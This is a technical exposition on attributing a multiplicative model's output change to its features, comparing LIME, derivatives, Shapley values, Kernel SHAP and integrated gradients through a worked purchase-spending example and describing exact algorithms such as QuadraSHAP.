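| Kernel width σ | q | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very wide | 0.5 | 8.125 | 61.875 | 14.625 | 84.625 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 12.35 | 71.06 | 21.39 | 104.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 17.60 | 81.71 | 29.40 | 128.71 |
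| close to 0 | close to 1 | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |

In a product, the width determines how much of the joint blocks each factor gets, and the total can range from just under the true difference to 1.5 times that difference. People usually think of the width as a technical setting that makes the explanation more or less local.

A narrow kernel also causes problems in practice. The default width for images is 0.25. With 20 image regions, a variant that lacks a single region has a weight of about one ten-millionth, and only about 2 in 100,000 random variants lack at most one. Nearly all the variants therefore have almost no influence on the regression, and the penalty dominates, pushing the coefficients towards zero. Tan and colleagues ran LIME on ImageNet images with different random seeds. Even with more than 2,000 variants per image, the sets of the 20 most important regions had an average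 overlap of only about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means identical. The surrogate explained almost none of the variation in the outputs. They instead sample variants by including each feature with probability q, and drop the weights. This converges to the same coefficients, and 200 to 400 variants were enough for stable results. When the product is known, sampling is unnecessary because the formula above gives the coefficients directly.

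Tan and colleagues also propose adding random noise to the actual values instead of resetting features to a baseline. For a plain product and independent noise with mean zero, this gives the derivatives at the actual values no matter how wide the noise is, because the noise in the other factors averages out.

### Tabular LIME

For tables of numbers, LIME by default divides each continuous feature into four bins with equal numbers of training rows. To make a variant, it picks a bin at random for each feature and then a value within that bin. The surrogate receives only a 1 or a 0 for each feature, with 1 meaning that the variant's value is in the same bin as the input's. (LIME's documentation describes the same coding for categorical features, with 1 for the same category.) The other bins take the place of a baseline, so there is no need to choose one.

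Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what the coefficients converge to as the number of variants grows, including a theorem for multiplicative functions. Let $s_j$ be the average of factor j over the input's own bin, $r_j$ its average over the other bins, and $m_j = (1-q)r_j + q s_j$ its average over all the weighted variants. With B bins and kernel width ν, their result becomes

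$$\beta_j = \frac{\prod_k m_k}{1-q}\left(\frac{s_j}{m_j} - 1\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + (B-1)\,e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}}.$$

The first part is a scale common to all the features, and the second is the relative deviation of the feature's own factor from its average. Since $s_j - m_j$ equals $(1-q)(s_j - r_j)$, this is equivalent to the earlier formula. In the purchase at q = 1/2, the common scale is 73.125. The amount is 11.1% above its average, the price 84.6% and the exchange rate 20%. Multiplying each deviation by the common scale again gives 8.125, 61.875 and 14.625.

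This version of the formula makes it easier to see that, in a single product of positive factors, the order of the coefficients is the same for every q. It depends only on the ratios $s_j/r_j$. The price rose twelvefold, the exchange rate by half and the amount by a quarter, so the price always comes first and the amount last. Changing the kernel width changes the sizes of the shares but not their order. The order may change when the model adds several products together or when factors can be negative.

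The value of q is lower here than in the image version because an input shares its bin with only 1/4 of the variants. With a wide kernel and four bins, q is 1/4, and using more bins lowers it further. The default width grows with the number of features, so with ten features q is just over 1/4. If the bin averages equaled this quarter's and last quarter's values, q = 1/4 would give the purchase a total of 64.78.

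Garreau and von Luxburg point out that, apart from sampling noise, the coefficients satisfy the dummy and additivity axioms. Features that the model does not use therefore get a coefficient of zero, and the theorem can be applied to a weighted sum of products one term at a time.

Any two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation. If the top bin for the price runs from 10 to 20, a purchase at 12 and a purchase of the same quantity at 19 have identical coefficients, although the second costs over 50% more. Completeness is therefore impossible in general, since one set of coefficients cannot add up to two different outputs. A small move across a bin boundary can also change the whole explanation. The choice of bins can give a feature a coefficient of zero, however strongly the model depends on it. This happens when the factor's average in the input's bin equals its average in the other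 bins. In one of their experiments with a linear model, changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero, because the input was now in the middle bin of every feature.

Coefficients can also change sign as the kernel width changes, which Garreau and von Luxburg observed in a model of wine quality and found worrying. This can happen when a factor in the product is negative. Suppose a firm used to sell 100 units at a loss of 6 each and now sells 200 at a profit of 2 each. The coefficient for units is 100 × (8q − 6), which is −200 at q = 1/2 and approaches +200 as q approaches 1. Selling more units lowers profit at the old margin and raises it at the new one, so each sign is correct for some margin. Someone who sees only one of these coefficients would not guess that the sign can change.

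The last problem arises when an input lines up with a distant region. Suppose a model of two features outputs 1 in a single cell of a four-by-four grid and 0 everywhere else. This model is a product of two indicators, one for the column and one for the row, and decision trees are sums of such products. For an input in the same column but three rows away, the output is 0 at the input and in all the cells around it, yet with a wide kernel the column feature gets a coefficient of 1/4 and the row feature gets −1/12. The column feature gets a positive coefficient because being in that column raises the output averaged over all the rows. In the same way, the loan applicant's sufficient income got credit for a refusal. Garreau and von Luxburg consider this behaviour undesirable in a method that people expect to be local, and suggest weights that depend on the actual distance instead of the number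 of differing bins. They add that such alignments are rarer when there are many features.

### How well the sum fits in practice

Nobody knows in advance how large a fitted model's joint parts are. Most studies measure a surrogate's fit with R², the proportion of the variance in the perturbed outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) trained increasingly complex networks on five datasets and fitted three kinds of surrogate to each. The linear surrogate's R² fell most steeply as the networks became more complex. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) used a flexible nonlinear surrogate instead and also sampled closer to the input, which made the errors significantly smaller and less variable. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applied LIME to models of energy use in buildings.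 It reports that LIME was stable where the models were nearly linear but worked poorly for a neural network whose predictions depended on building type in a very nonlinear way.

This evidence is consistent with products causing the poor fit, but it doesn't prove that they do. A linear surrogate can also fit poorly when the model is nonlinear in a single feature and has no interactions. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, traces poor fidelity to the sampling and the representation of the features as well as to a surrogate that is too simple. In Tabular LIME, binning alone is enough to cause errors. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, found that the surrogate's local error generally stays above zero even when the model is linear.

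A high R² does not rule out large errors either. The surrogate for the purchase has an R² of 0.95, which most people would accept without further checking, but it is off by 11 on a purchase of 90.

In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) looked for the coefficients that best approximate a product of features that are each 0 or 1, or a sum of two such products. For every set of features, they compared the change in output on inserting or deleting that set with the sum of its features' coefficients, then added up the errors. Even with the best possible coefficients, the total error grew exponentially with the number of features.

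Part of that growth comes from the number of sets, since d features have $2^d$ of them. Take a product of ten features that are all 1. Deleting any one or more of them reduces the output from 1 to 0. If every feature gets 0.2, the errors add up to 251, but that is only about 0.25 per set. However, these attributions add up to 2 rather than 1, so they fit the deletions well but violate completeness. You et al. prove that the error disappears if the explanation may have one term for each group of features that multiply. But a single product then gets only one term, as with Sivill and Flach's groups.

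Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show more generally, in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, that LIME, plain derivatives, gradient × input and five other methods all fit a linear function to the model, but differ in the neighbourhood they fit it over and in how they measure error. They also prove that for any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the gap between the model and the nearest linear function. For example, the derivatives at this quarter's values describe small changes around 90 very well, but they imply that last quarter's spending was 90 − 130.5 = −40.5. Methods often disagree in practice too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

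### Where the approximation is the right tool

If the neighbourhood determines the approximation, it makes sense to start from the changes one cares about. A procurement manager about to renegotiate wants to know how much a lower price would save now. The derivative at the actual values gives a saving of 7.5 for each unit off the price, as long as the amount and the exchange rate stay where they are. A share of last quarter's increase would be the wrong number for this purpose, even if it satisfied every axiom. The full effect of 82.5 correctly measures what the company would have saved at the old price, provided nobody adds it to the full effects of the other two features.

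These methods also require little computation. In a plain product with no zeros, each derivative is the output divided by the factor, so three features need only three divisions. For a black box, the full effects require one run of the model per feature plus one for the input itself. Tabular LIME runs the model 5,000 times by default, which is a lot for three features but very little for 20, where there are more than a million coalitions. If the model is a single product of positive factors and only the ranking matters, any q works.

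When the factors change only a little, even the total is nearly right. If all three factors rise by 1% from this quarter's values, spending rises by 2.73, and the derivatives at the starting point predict 2.70. If each rises by 10%, spending rises by 33.1%, and the prediction is 30%. With more factors, the changes must be smaller for the approximation to hold. If 20 factors each rise by 5%, the output rises by 165%, but the derivatives at the start predict a rise of 100%, and those at the end predict 253%.

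## Sharing the joint part with Shapley values

Derivatives don't add up to the 86 because they leave out the blocks that several features share, or count them more than once. Shapley values count each block exactly once and split it equally among the features that produce it. Averaging over LIME-style fits gives the same shares, as does a single regression, which makes it easier to see how the two families of methods differ.

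### The parts of the 86

Write each feature as its baseline value plus a fraction of its change. The amount is 4 + u, the price is 1 + 11v and the exchange rate is 1 + 0.5w, where u, v and w were all 0 last quarter and are all 1 now. Multiplying out gives

$$(4+u)(1+11v)(1+0.5w) = 4 + u + 44v + 2w + 11uv + 0.5uw + 22vw + 5.5uvw.$$

The 4 is last quarter's spending, and the other seven terms add up to the 86. A term with one letter is the effect of changing that feature alone. A term with more than one letter is zero unless all the features in it have changed.

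For a black box, we can find the parts by subtraction. The joint part of price and exchange rate is the output with both present, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the baseline output: 72 − 48 − 6 + 4 = 22. In general, the part that belongs to a set of features S is

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

which mathematicians call the Möbius transform of v. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, call the parts synergies. They prove that, for a given baseline, this is the only full account of the interactions that satisfies a few modest conditions. One condition is that a group of features has no joint effect if the output stays constant whatever values they take while the other features stay at the baseline. People who agree on the baseline can therefore only disagree about who gets the joint parts.

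The Shapley value gives each feature its own part, half of every pair it belongs to and a third of the triple:

| Part | Size | Amount | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amount alone | 1 | 1 | | |
| price alone | 44 | | 44 | |
| exchange rate alone | 2 | | | 2 |
| amount and price | 11 | 5.5 | 5.5 | |
| amount and exchange rate | 0.5 | 0.25 | | 0.25 |
| price and exchange rate | 22 | | 11 | 11 |
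| all three | 5.5 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| total | 86 | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 |

The joint parts add up to 39, or 45% of the difference. They matter most for the exchange rate, which would have added only 2 by itself. It gets 11 of its 15.08 because the price rose at the same time.

Averaging over the six orders in which the features can join gives the same result:

| Order of joining | Amount adds | Price adds | Exchange rate adds |
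|---|---|---|---|
| amount, price, exchange rate | 1 | 55 | 30 |
| amount, exchange rate, price | 1 | 82.5 | 2.5 |
| price, amount, exchange rate | 12 | 44 | 30 |
| price, exchange rate, amount | 18 | 44 | 24 |
| exchange rate, amount, price | 1.5 | 82.5 | 2 |
| exchange rate, price, amount | 18 | 66 | 2 |
| average | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 |

The price adds the most in every order, so it ranks first with or without averaging. The averaging does affect how the amount and the exchange rate rank, because which of them adds more depends on the order. For example, the amount adds more than the exchange rate in the last order but much less in the first.

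### Formulas for two and three factors

Sun and Sundararajan write the shares out for small products. For $x_1x_2$, with baseline values $r_i$ and actual values $s_i$, the first feature gets

$$\phi_1 = (s_1 - r_1)\,\frac{r_2 + s_2}{2},$$

its own change times the average of the other feature's old and new values. Without the exchange rate, the amount gets 1 × (1 + 12)/2 = 6.5, as before. For $x_1x_2x_3$, the share is

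$$\phi_1 = (s_1 - r_1)\left[\frac{r_2r_3 + s_2s_3}{3} + \frac{s_2r_3 + r_2s_3}{6}\right].$$

Here the amount gets (1 + 18)/3 + (12 + 1.5)/6 = 8.58. The weights come from the six orders in which the features can join. The amount joins first in two of them, last in two, after only the price in one, and after only the exchange rate in one. Exchanging the indices gives the formulas for the other features.

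With three factors, it is tempting to multiply the change by the average of each of the other factors. For the amount this gives 1 × 6.5 × 1.25 = 8.125, which is LIME's coefficient at q = 1/2 and slightly too low. The correct share can also take the form

$$\phi_1 = (s_1 - r_1)\left[\frac{r_2+s_2}{2}\cdot\frac{r_3+s_3}{2} + \frac{(s_2-r_2)(s_3-r_3)}{12}\right],$$

so the shortcut misses a twelfth of the triple block, here 0.46, for each feature.

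### Why no other division satisfies the axioms

The four axioms from game theory single out the Shapley value among rules that use only the outputs of coalitions. Other methods also use points in between, such as the spending at a price of 6, and those axioms alone do not exclude them. Sun and Sundararajan prove a theorem that covers such methods too. It applies to *multilinear functions*, which are sums of products in which no variable has a power above one. They consider every method whose shares add up to the difference, and show that only one satisfies five axioms. Three are familiar by now: dummy (an unused variable gets nothing), additivity (we can divide a sum term by term) and affine scale invariance (units and zero points make no difference). The other two are:

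- Conditional nonnegativity: suppose that raising a variable never lowers the output anywhere between the baseline and the actual values. Then the variable's share is not negative if the variable rose, and not positive if it fell.
- Anonymity: relabelling the variables does not change the shares.

The one method is the Shapley value.

The axioms exclude some methods that look reasonable. An analyst might divide this quarter's 90 among the features using a baseline of zero, do the same with last quarter's 4, and subtract. Each feature then gets 30 − 1.33 = 28.67, for a total of 86. But if the exchange rate had stayed at 1, so that spending rose from 4 to 60, this method would still assign the exchange rate 18.67 of the increase. Sun and Sundararajan point out that this explains a change from the old values to zero and then from zero to the new values, which is not what happened. The method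 violates affine scale invariance because its result depends on where each variable's zero is set.

The expansion in u, v and w already contains most of a proof. By affine scale invariance, we can replace the three features with u, v and w, which all go from 0 to 1. The argument that divided the rectangle then works for every term: additivity separates the terms, dummy excludes the features that a term does not contain, and anonymity splits the term equally among the rest. (Conditional nonnegativity has only a technical role here. Additivity alone tells us how shares scale when we multiply a term by a fraction, and the extra axiom extends this to irrational numbers.)

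Game theorists call terms such as uv *unanimity games* because they have a nonzero value only when every member is present. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves Shapley's original theorem from the fact that every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games.

Sun and Sundararajan use a longer argument that also shows what happens without anonymity. Under the other four axioms, the shares must still be a weighted average over the orders of joining, but the weights may differ. Suppose the firm always settles the amount first, then negotiates the price, and learns the exchange rate only when it pays. It could put all the weight on the first order and report 1, 55 and 30. This fixed sequence arguably gives the firm a reason to treat the variables unequally, although Sun and Sundararajan see no prior reason to do so.

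The theorem is deliberately restricted to multilinear functions. Even if only one method satisfies some axioms for all functions, several may satisfy them for a particular function. We usually know the formula before we choose a method, so a theorem about products is more useful for dividing a product.

### Averaging over the presence probability

LIME's coefficient for a factor depends on the presence probability q, and the Shapley value is the average of that coefficient over all values of q from 0 to 1:

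$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \beta_i(q)\,dq = (s_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \prod_{j\neq i}\bigl[(1-q)\,r_j + q\,s_j\bigr]\,dq.$$

To see why, consider a block that k features share. It counts towards one of them only when the other k − 1 are present, which happens with probability $q^{k-1}$. The average of $q^{k-1}$ over q from 0 to 1 is 1/k, so each of the k features gets an equal share of the block.

The random queue leads to the same formula. Let every feature arrive at a random moment between 0 and 1, independently of the others, which makes all orders equally likely. When a feature arrives at moment q, each of the others has already arrived with probability q. The probability that a particular set of s features has arrived and the remaining d − s − 1 have not is $q^s(1-q)^{d-s-1}$, and

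$$\int_0^1 q^s(1-q)^{d-s-1}\,dq = \frac{s!\,(d-s-1)!}{d!},$$

which is the weight in Shapley's formula. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) names this the Beta-integral identity. The idea goes back to Guillermo Owen, who in 1972 extended games from whole coalitions to probabilities of joining. Mohammadi and colleagues use the version for products, where the expression inside the integral is easy to evaluate because it is itself a product.

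With three factors, each coefficient is a quadratic function of q. Simpson's rule gives the exact average of a quadratic by adding the value at one end, four times the value in the middle and the value at the other end, then dividing by six:

| | q = 0 | q = 1/2 | q = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1 | 8.125 | 18 | 8.58 |
| Price | 44 | 61.875 | 82.5 | 62.33 |
| Exchange rate | 2 | 14.625 | 30 | 15.08 |
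| Total | 47 | 84.625 | 130.5 | 86 |

The last row is (47 + 4 × 84.625 + 130.5)/6 = 86. The first and third columns are the derivative-based shares at the baseline and at the actual values, and the second is LIME with a very wide kernel. None of the three adds up to 86, but their weighted average does, and the weights don't have to be adjusted for a particular purchase. The gap is larger for the logical AND of ten features. At q = 1/2 each feature gets 1/512, but averaging $q^9$ over q gives each feature 1/10, so the ten shares add up to 1.

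Marichal and Mathonet suggest an interpretation of the difference between these shares and those at q = 1/2, the Banzhaf index. Suppose we don't know how likely features are to be present. Averaging over a single unknown probability shared by all features gives the Shapley value, while averaging separately over an unknown probability for each feature gives the Banzhaf index. With a shared probability, the other factors tend to be high together or low together, which raises the average of their product. In the purchase, this accounts for the missing twelfth of the triple block.

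### The same shares from one regression

LIME fits one linear surrogate, while the average over q combines infinitely many. A single regression can also produce Shapley values if it has the right weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017) derived these weights in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and called the method Kernel SHAP. They note that LIME's own weights are heuristic and do not produce Shapley values.

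The regression chooses an intercept $\beta_0$ and one coefficient per feature. As Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write it, the problem is

$$\min_{\beta_0,\dots,\beta_d}\; \sum_{0<|S|<d} \mu(S)\Bigl(\beta_0 + \sum_{i\in S}\beta_i - v(S)\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

subject to two constraints:

$$\beta_0 = v(\emptyset), \qquad \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta_i = v(D).$$

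The surrogate must reproduce the baseline output and the actual output exactly, so the coefficients add up to the difference between them. For all other coalitions it only has to come as close as the weights demand. The exact solution of this problem is the Shapley value. (The weight formula divides by zero for the empty and the full coalition. Lundberg and Lee treat those two weights as infinite, which amounts to the same constraints.)

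The weights are largest for coalitions that contain almost no features or almost all of them. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of 0.0014. LIME instead gives large weights only to coalitions close to the input.

With three features, all six intermediate coalitions have a weight of 1/3, so the constraints alone separate Kernel SHAP from LIME with a very wide kernel:

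| At actual values | Spending | LIME surrogate | Kernel SHAP surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | −5.75 | 4 |
| amount | 5 | 2.38 | 12.58 |
| price | 48 | 56.13 | 66.33 |
| exchange rate | 6 | 8.88 | 19.08 |
| amount, price | 60 | 64.25 | 74.92 |
| amount, exchange rate | 7.5 | 17 | 27.67 |
| price, exchange rate | 72 | 70.75 | 81.42 |
| all three | 90 | 78.88 | 90 |

The Kernel SHAP surrogate is right about both quarters and too high everywhere else, by 7.6 to 20.2. Its squared errors add up to about three times those of the LIME surrogate. Shapley values are therefore unsuitable for predicting, for example, what the firm would have spent at the old exchange rate. Subtracting the exchange rate's Shapley value of 15.08 from 90 gives 74.92, but the true answer is 60.

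The weights start to matter when we add a fourth feature, such as the day of the week, which the spending formula ignores. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) shows that a regression with equal weights and no constraints gives the Banzhaf values, which for the purchase add up to 1.375 less than 86. If we keep the equal weights and add the two constraints, the regression spreads the missing 1.375 evenly over the four features, so the day of the week gets 0.34. With Kernel SHAP's weights, coalitions of two count half as much as coalitions of one or three, and the day of the week gets 0. Constraining the total is therefore not enough to turn LIME into a Shapley method.

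Abraham Charnes and colleagues had already derived Shapley values from a constrained regression in 1988, as Lundberg and Lee acknowledge. *Beyond Additivity* (Jialai She, 2025) argues that the regression reveals a hidden assumption that a coalition's worth is roughly the sum of its members' values, plus random error. This seems right as a warning about the surrogate, which can be off by 20 on a purchase of 7.50. But neither the averages over orders nor the axioms require a sum to fit well, and the regression gives the same 8.58, 62.33 and 15.08 however large its errors are. The paper proposes learning a transformation that makes the outputs additive. For a product of positive factors, the logarithm does this exactly.

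### When a feature appears as a power

All these routes lead to the same shares for spending partly because its formula is multilinear. *Integrated gradients* is another method with roots in game theory. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed it in 1974, economists used it to divide costs, and researchers later applied it to neural networks. Feature i gets its change times the average of its derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

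$$(s_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r + t(s-r)\bigr)\,dt.$$

For a plain product, the derivative at a fraction t of the way along the line, times the change, is the coefficient $\beta_i(t)$, so the average is again the Shapley value. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree for every baseline and input if the function is multilinear, or multilinear plus terms that each depend on a single feature. For any other function, they disagree for at least one baseline and input.

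The simplest function on which Shapley values and integrated gradients disagree is $x_1^2x_2$, with both features going from 0 to 1. The output is zero until both features are present, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2$. On the straight line between the endpoints, where both features equal $t$, this is $2t^2$, which averages 2/3. Integrated gradients therefore give 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$, an equal share for each of the three factors in $x_1 \cdot x_1 \cdot x_2$.

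In the rectangle picture, integrated gradients split the corner along its diagonal, and each feature gets the triangle that borders its own strip. For $x_1x_2$, the two triangles contribute equally. For $x_1^2x_2$, a small area of a given size contributes more where $x_1$ is large, so $x_1$ gets two thirds of the total. Sun and Sundararajan's proof uses this picture. The two triangles contribute equally in every possible rectangle only if the joint effect has the same density everywhere, which makes the function multilinear apart from terms in single features.

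Ratios are not multilinear either, and here the disagreement can affect ordinary business figures. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses both methods to explain changes in such figures, describes an online service whose success rate fell from 50 out of 70 requests to 100 out of 150, a drop of 4.76 percentage points. Shapley values assign 52.4 points of this change to the number of successes and −57.1 to the number of requests, while integrated gradients assign 47.6 and −52.4. For each input, the two methods differ by about as much as the whole drop.

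Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a higher power, $x_1^{100}x_2$, with a baseline of zero and both features equal to 2. The output is $2^{101}$. Shapley values give half to each feature, while integrated gradients give 100/101 to $x_1$ and 1/101 to $x_2$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split unsophisticated and intuitively incorrect for someone who knows the formula, and they call the integrated gradients split much more equitable.

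This has some merit, since a 1% rise in $x_1$ multiplies the output by 2.7, while a 1% rise in $x_2$ multiplies it by 1.01. Shapley values also depend on how many steps we split the change into. If both features in $x_1^2x_2$ rise from 0 to 1 in two equal steps and we divide each step's change in output separately, $x_1$ gets 0.625 in total instead of 0.5. As the number of steps grows, its share approaches 2/3, which is the share that integrated gradients gives regardless of the number of steps.

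Integrated gradients also do better when the features are amounts of the same thing. Suppose a firm ships 1 tonne from one plant and 3 tonnes from another, and pays a surcharge of 100 for each tonne above a combined 3. Neither plant would have caused the surcharge alone, so the Shapley values are 50 each. Integrated gradients give 25 and 75, in proportion to the tonnes, which seems fairer because the tonnes are interchangeable. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* lists this property, proportionality, as an axiom, and *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) describes it as desirable in computer vision.

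An exponent depends on how someone recorded the feature, which is an argument for using Shapley values. If the data contain $y = x_1^{100}$ instead of $x_1$, the formula becomes $y \cdot x_2$ and integrated gradients give half to each feature, though the output is the same. Shapley values use only the coalition outputs, which stay the same whether a table lists the side of a square or its area. Integrated gradients have the same problem in the running example if the firm quotes its exchange rate the other way round, so that spending is a·p divided by the rate. The Shapley values are still 8.58, 62.33 and 15.08, but integrated gradients now give 8.36, 60.66 and 16.98. This change is hard to defend if a bonus depends on the price's share, because the purchase is the same.

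Integrated gradients can also lower a feature's share when the feature increases. Suppose an employer reimburses hotel nights at the actual price, for at most ten nights. For ten nights at 100, both methods give 500 to the nights and 500 to the price, measured from zero. For twenty nights at 100, the reimbursement is still 1,000 and the Shapley values are still 500 each. Integrated gradients, however, give the nights only 250, because half of the straight line from zero now lies beyond the ten-night limit, where extra nights add nothing. If the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its Shapley value. This property of Shapley values is called demand monotonicity. *Explaining Risks* (2025) counts monotonicity among the most important kinds of domain knowledge in finance. It also notes that if one feature adds at least as much as another to every coalition,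 its Shapley value is at least as large.

In the $x_1^{100}x_2$ example, some of the oddity comes from the baseline of zero, which makes the whole output joint. With a baseline of 1 for both features, the Shapley values are about three quarters for $x_1$ and one quarter for $x_2$. Adding $x_2$ last doubles an enormous number, which is why its share may still look large. Integrated gradients still give $x_2$ about 1%.

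Sarpong and Commey write that asking which of two explanations is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. For a known formula, though, integrated gradients make sense if the intermediate inputs are meaningful and the features have a natural scale, such as weight in tonnes. A feature that is a category, or merely present or absent, has no intermediate values to integrate over. Some functions also lack the derivatives that integrated gradients need. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of a function that returns the larger of two features, when both rise from 0 to 1 together.

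We can avoid the choice with many multiplicative models. A tariff may contain a complicated curve for the driver's age, but the tariff is multilinear in its factors. If we apply integrated gradients to the factors, so that the input for age changes from 1.0 to 1.8 rather than from 45 to 19, the result is the Shapley value.

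## Computing Shapley values when there are many factors

Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, and with 50 features there are about $10^{15}$. A computer that runs the model a billion times per second would need 13 days to evaluate them all, and with 100 features it would need 40 trillion years. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, cite proofs that computing exact Shapley values for neural networks is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for all models. Exact values are much easier to compute for a product, even one with thousands of factors.

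### Adding one factor at a time

When a feature joins a coalition, the product changes by the feature's own change times all the other factors, each at its actual or baseline value. Shapley's weights depend only on how many features are already in the coalition, so for each size k we need only the sum of all products of the other factors in which exactly k of them have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values.

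Sun and Sundararajan build up these totals one factor at a time. Let $X_{k,m}$ be the total for size k when we count only the first m of the other factors. Factor m either has its actual value, so that k − 1 of the earlier factors do too, or its baseline value, so that k of the earlier factors have their actual values:

$$X_{k,m} = s_m\,X_{k-1,m-1} + r_m\,X_{k,m-1}, \qquad X_{0,0} = 1,$$

where totals for impossible sizes are zero. The share is then

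$$\phi_i = (s_i - r_i)\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\frac{k!\,(d-1-k)!}{d!}\,X_{k,d-1}.$$

For the amount in the running example, the other factors are the price, which goes from 1 to 12, and the exchange rate, which goes from 1 to 1.5:

| Factors counted so far | None at actual value | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | | |
| price | 1 | 12 | |
| price and exchange rate | 1 | 13.5 | 18 |
| Shapley weight | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

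The total of 13.5 is 1.5 × 1 + 1 × 12. Weighting the last row of totals gives 0.33 + 2.25 + 6 = 8.58. The amount's change is 1, so its share is also 8.58. For the price, the last row is 4, 11 and 7.5, and its weighted sum is 5.67. Multiplying that by the price's change of 11 gives a share of 62.33.

This saves no work with three features. But for 50 features, the table has 1,275 cells, while the other 49 features form 563 trillion coalitions. The number of steps per feature grows with d², and a program needs to store only the latest row. For a weighted sum of products, we make one table per product and add up the shares.

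Repeating the calculation for every feature takes on the order of d³ steps, most of them redundant, because the tables for two features differ by a single factor. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, avoid this redundancy with an algorithm called PKeX-Shapley. It builds one set of totals from the first feature forwards and another from the last feature backwards. To leave out feature i, it combines the totals for the features before i with those for the features after it. Computing all d shares then takes on the order of d² steps per product. Some older algorithms for trees instead recover the totals by fitting a polynomial through several points, but Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet find this method numerically unstable with about 50 or more features.

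### Two nodes for three factors

QuadraSHAP, the later method by Mohammadi and colleagues, avoids the totals by using the earlier result that a feature's share is the coefficient $\beta_i(q)$ averaged over the presence probability q. For a product of d factors, this coefficient is a polynomial in q of degree at most d − 1, because each of the other d − 1 factors is linear in q. For three factors, Simpson's rule computed the average exactly from three values of q. *Gauss–Legendre quadrature* needs only two, because it chooses the values of q, called nodes, as well as their weights. With m nodes, there are m positions and m weights to choose, which is enough to make the rule exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. Therefore, ⌈d/2⌉ nodes (half of d, rounded up) give the exact Shapley values for d factors.

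With two nodes, the positions are $\tfrac12 \pm \tfrac{1}{2\sqrt3}$, or about 0.211 and 0.789, and each has a weight of one half. At q = 0.211, the amount is 4.211, the price is 3.325 and the exchange rate is 1.106. The amount changes by 1, so its entry at this node is 1 × 3.325 × 1.106, or about 3.68.

| | q = 0.211 | q = 0.789 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 3.68 | 13.49 | 8.58 |
| Price | 51.22 | 73.45 | 62.33 |
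| Exchange rate | 7.00 | 23.17 | 15.08 |
| Total | 61.90 | 110.10 | 86 |

A one-node rule would use only q = 1/2, where each share is too low by 0.46, as before.

At each node, QuadraSHAP multiplies all the factors together once, then divides out each feature's own factor in turn. The work is therefore proportional to the number of features times the number of nodes. If a factor is zero at a node, QuadraSHAP multiplies the factors before and after the feature instead of dividing. Long products can also overflow, since multiplying 1,024 factors of 2 gives a number too large for double-precision arithmetic to store. QuadraSHAP avoids this by adding logarithms and tracking the signs separately.

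### Models that qualify

The same calculation works for any weighted sum of products with one factor per feature. Mohammadi and colleagues list the common models of this kind:

| Model | Output to divide | Factor for one feature | Number of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-link regression | expected cost, count or rate | exponential of the feature's term | 1 |
| Cox survival model | risk relative to the shared risk | exponential of coefficient × value | 1 |
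| Logistic regression | odds | exponential of coefficient × value | 1 |
| Naive Bayes classifier | odds | how much likelier the value is in one class than in the other | 1 |
| Product-kernel model | prediction or score | similarity to one training example | one per training example |
| Trees and rule lists | prediction | for example, 1 if the value passes the tests on it, otherwise 0 | one per leaf or rule |

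(The logarithm of any of the first four outputs is a plain sum, so these methods only matter to someone who wants shares of the cost, risk or odds itself.)

Using background data requires a separate product for each pair of training example and background row. A kernel model with 800 training examples and 30 background rows therefore has 24,000 products, but ⌈d/2⌉ quadrature nodes are still enough for each product.

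### How many nodes are enough

For 1,000 features, an exact answer takes 500 nodes. Usually far fewer will do, and QuadraSHAP can work out a sufficient number before it starts. Let $M_j$ be the larger of $|r_j|$ and $|s_j|$. With m nodes, the error in feature i's share is at most

$$|s_i - r_i|\prod_{j\neq i} M_j \cdot B(m, \Lambda_i), \qquad \Lambda_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{|s_j - r_j|}{M_j}.$$

The first part is the scale of the product. $\Lambda_i$ measures how much the other factors change relative to their size, and B is a known function that falls at least geometrically as m grows. The program uses the smallest m that brings the bound below a chosen tolerance for every feature, or ⌈d/2⌉ if no smaller m does.

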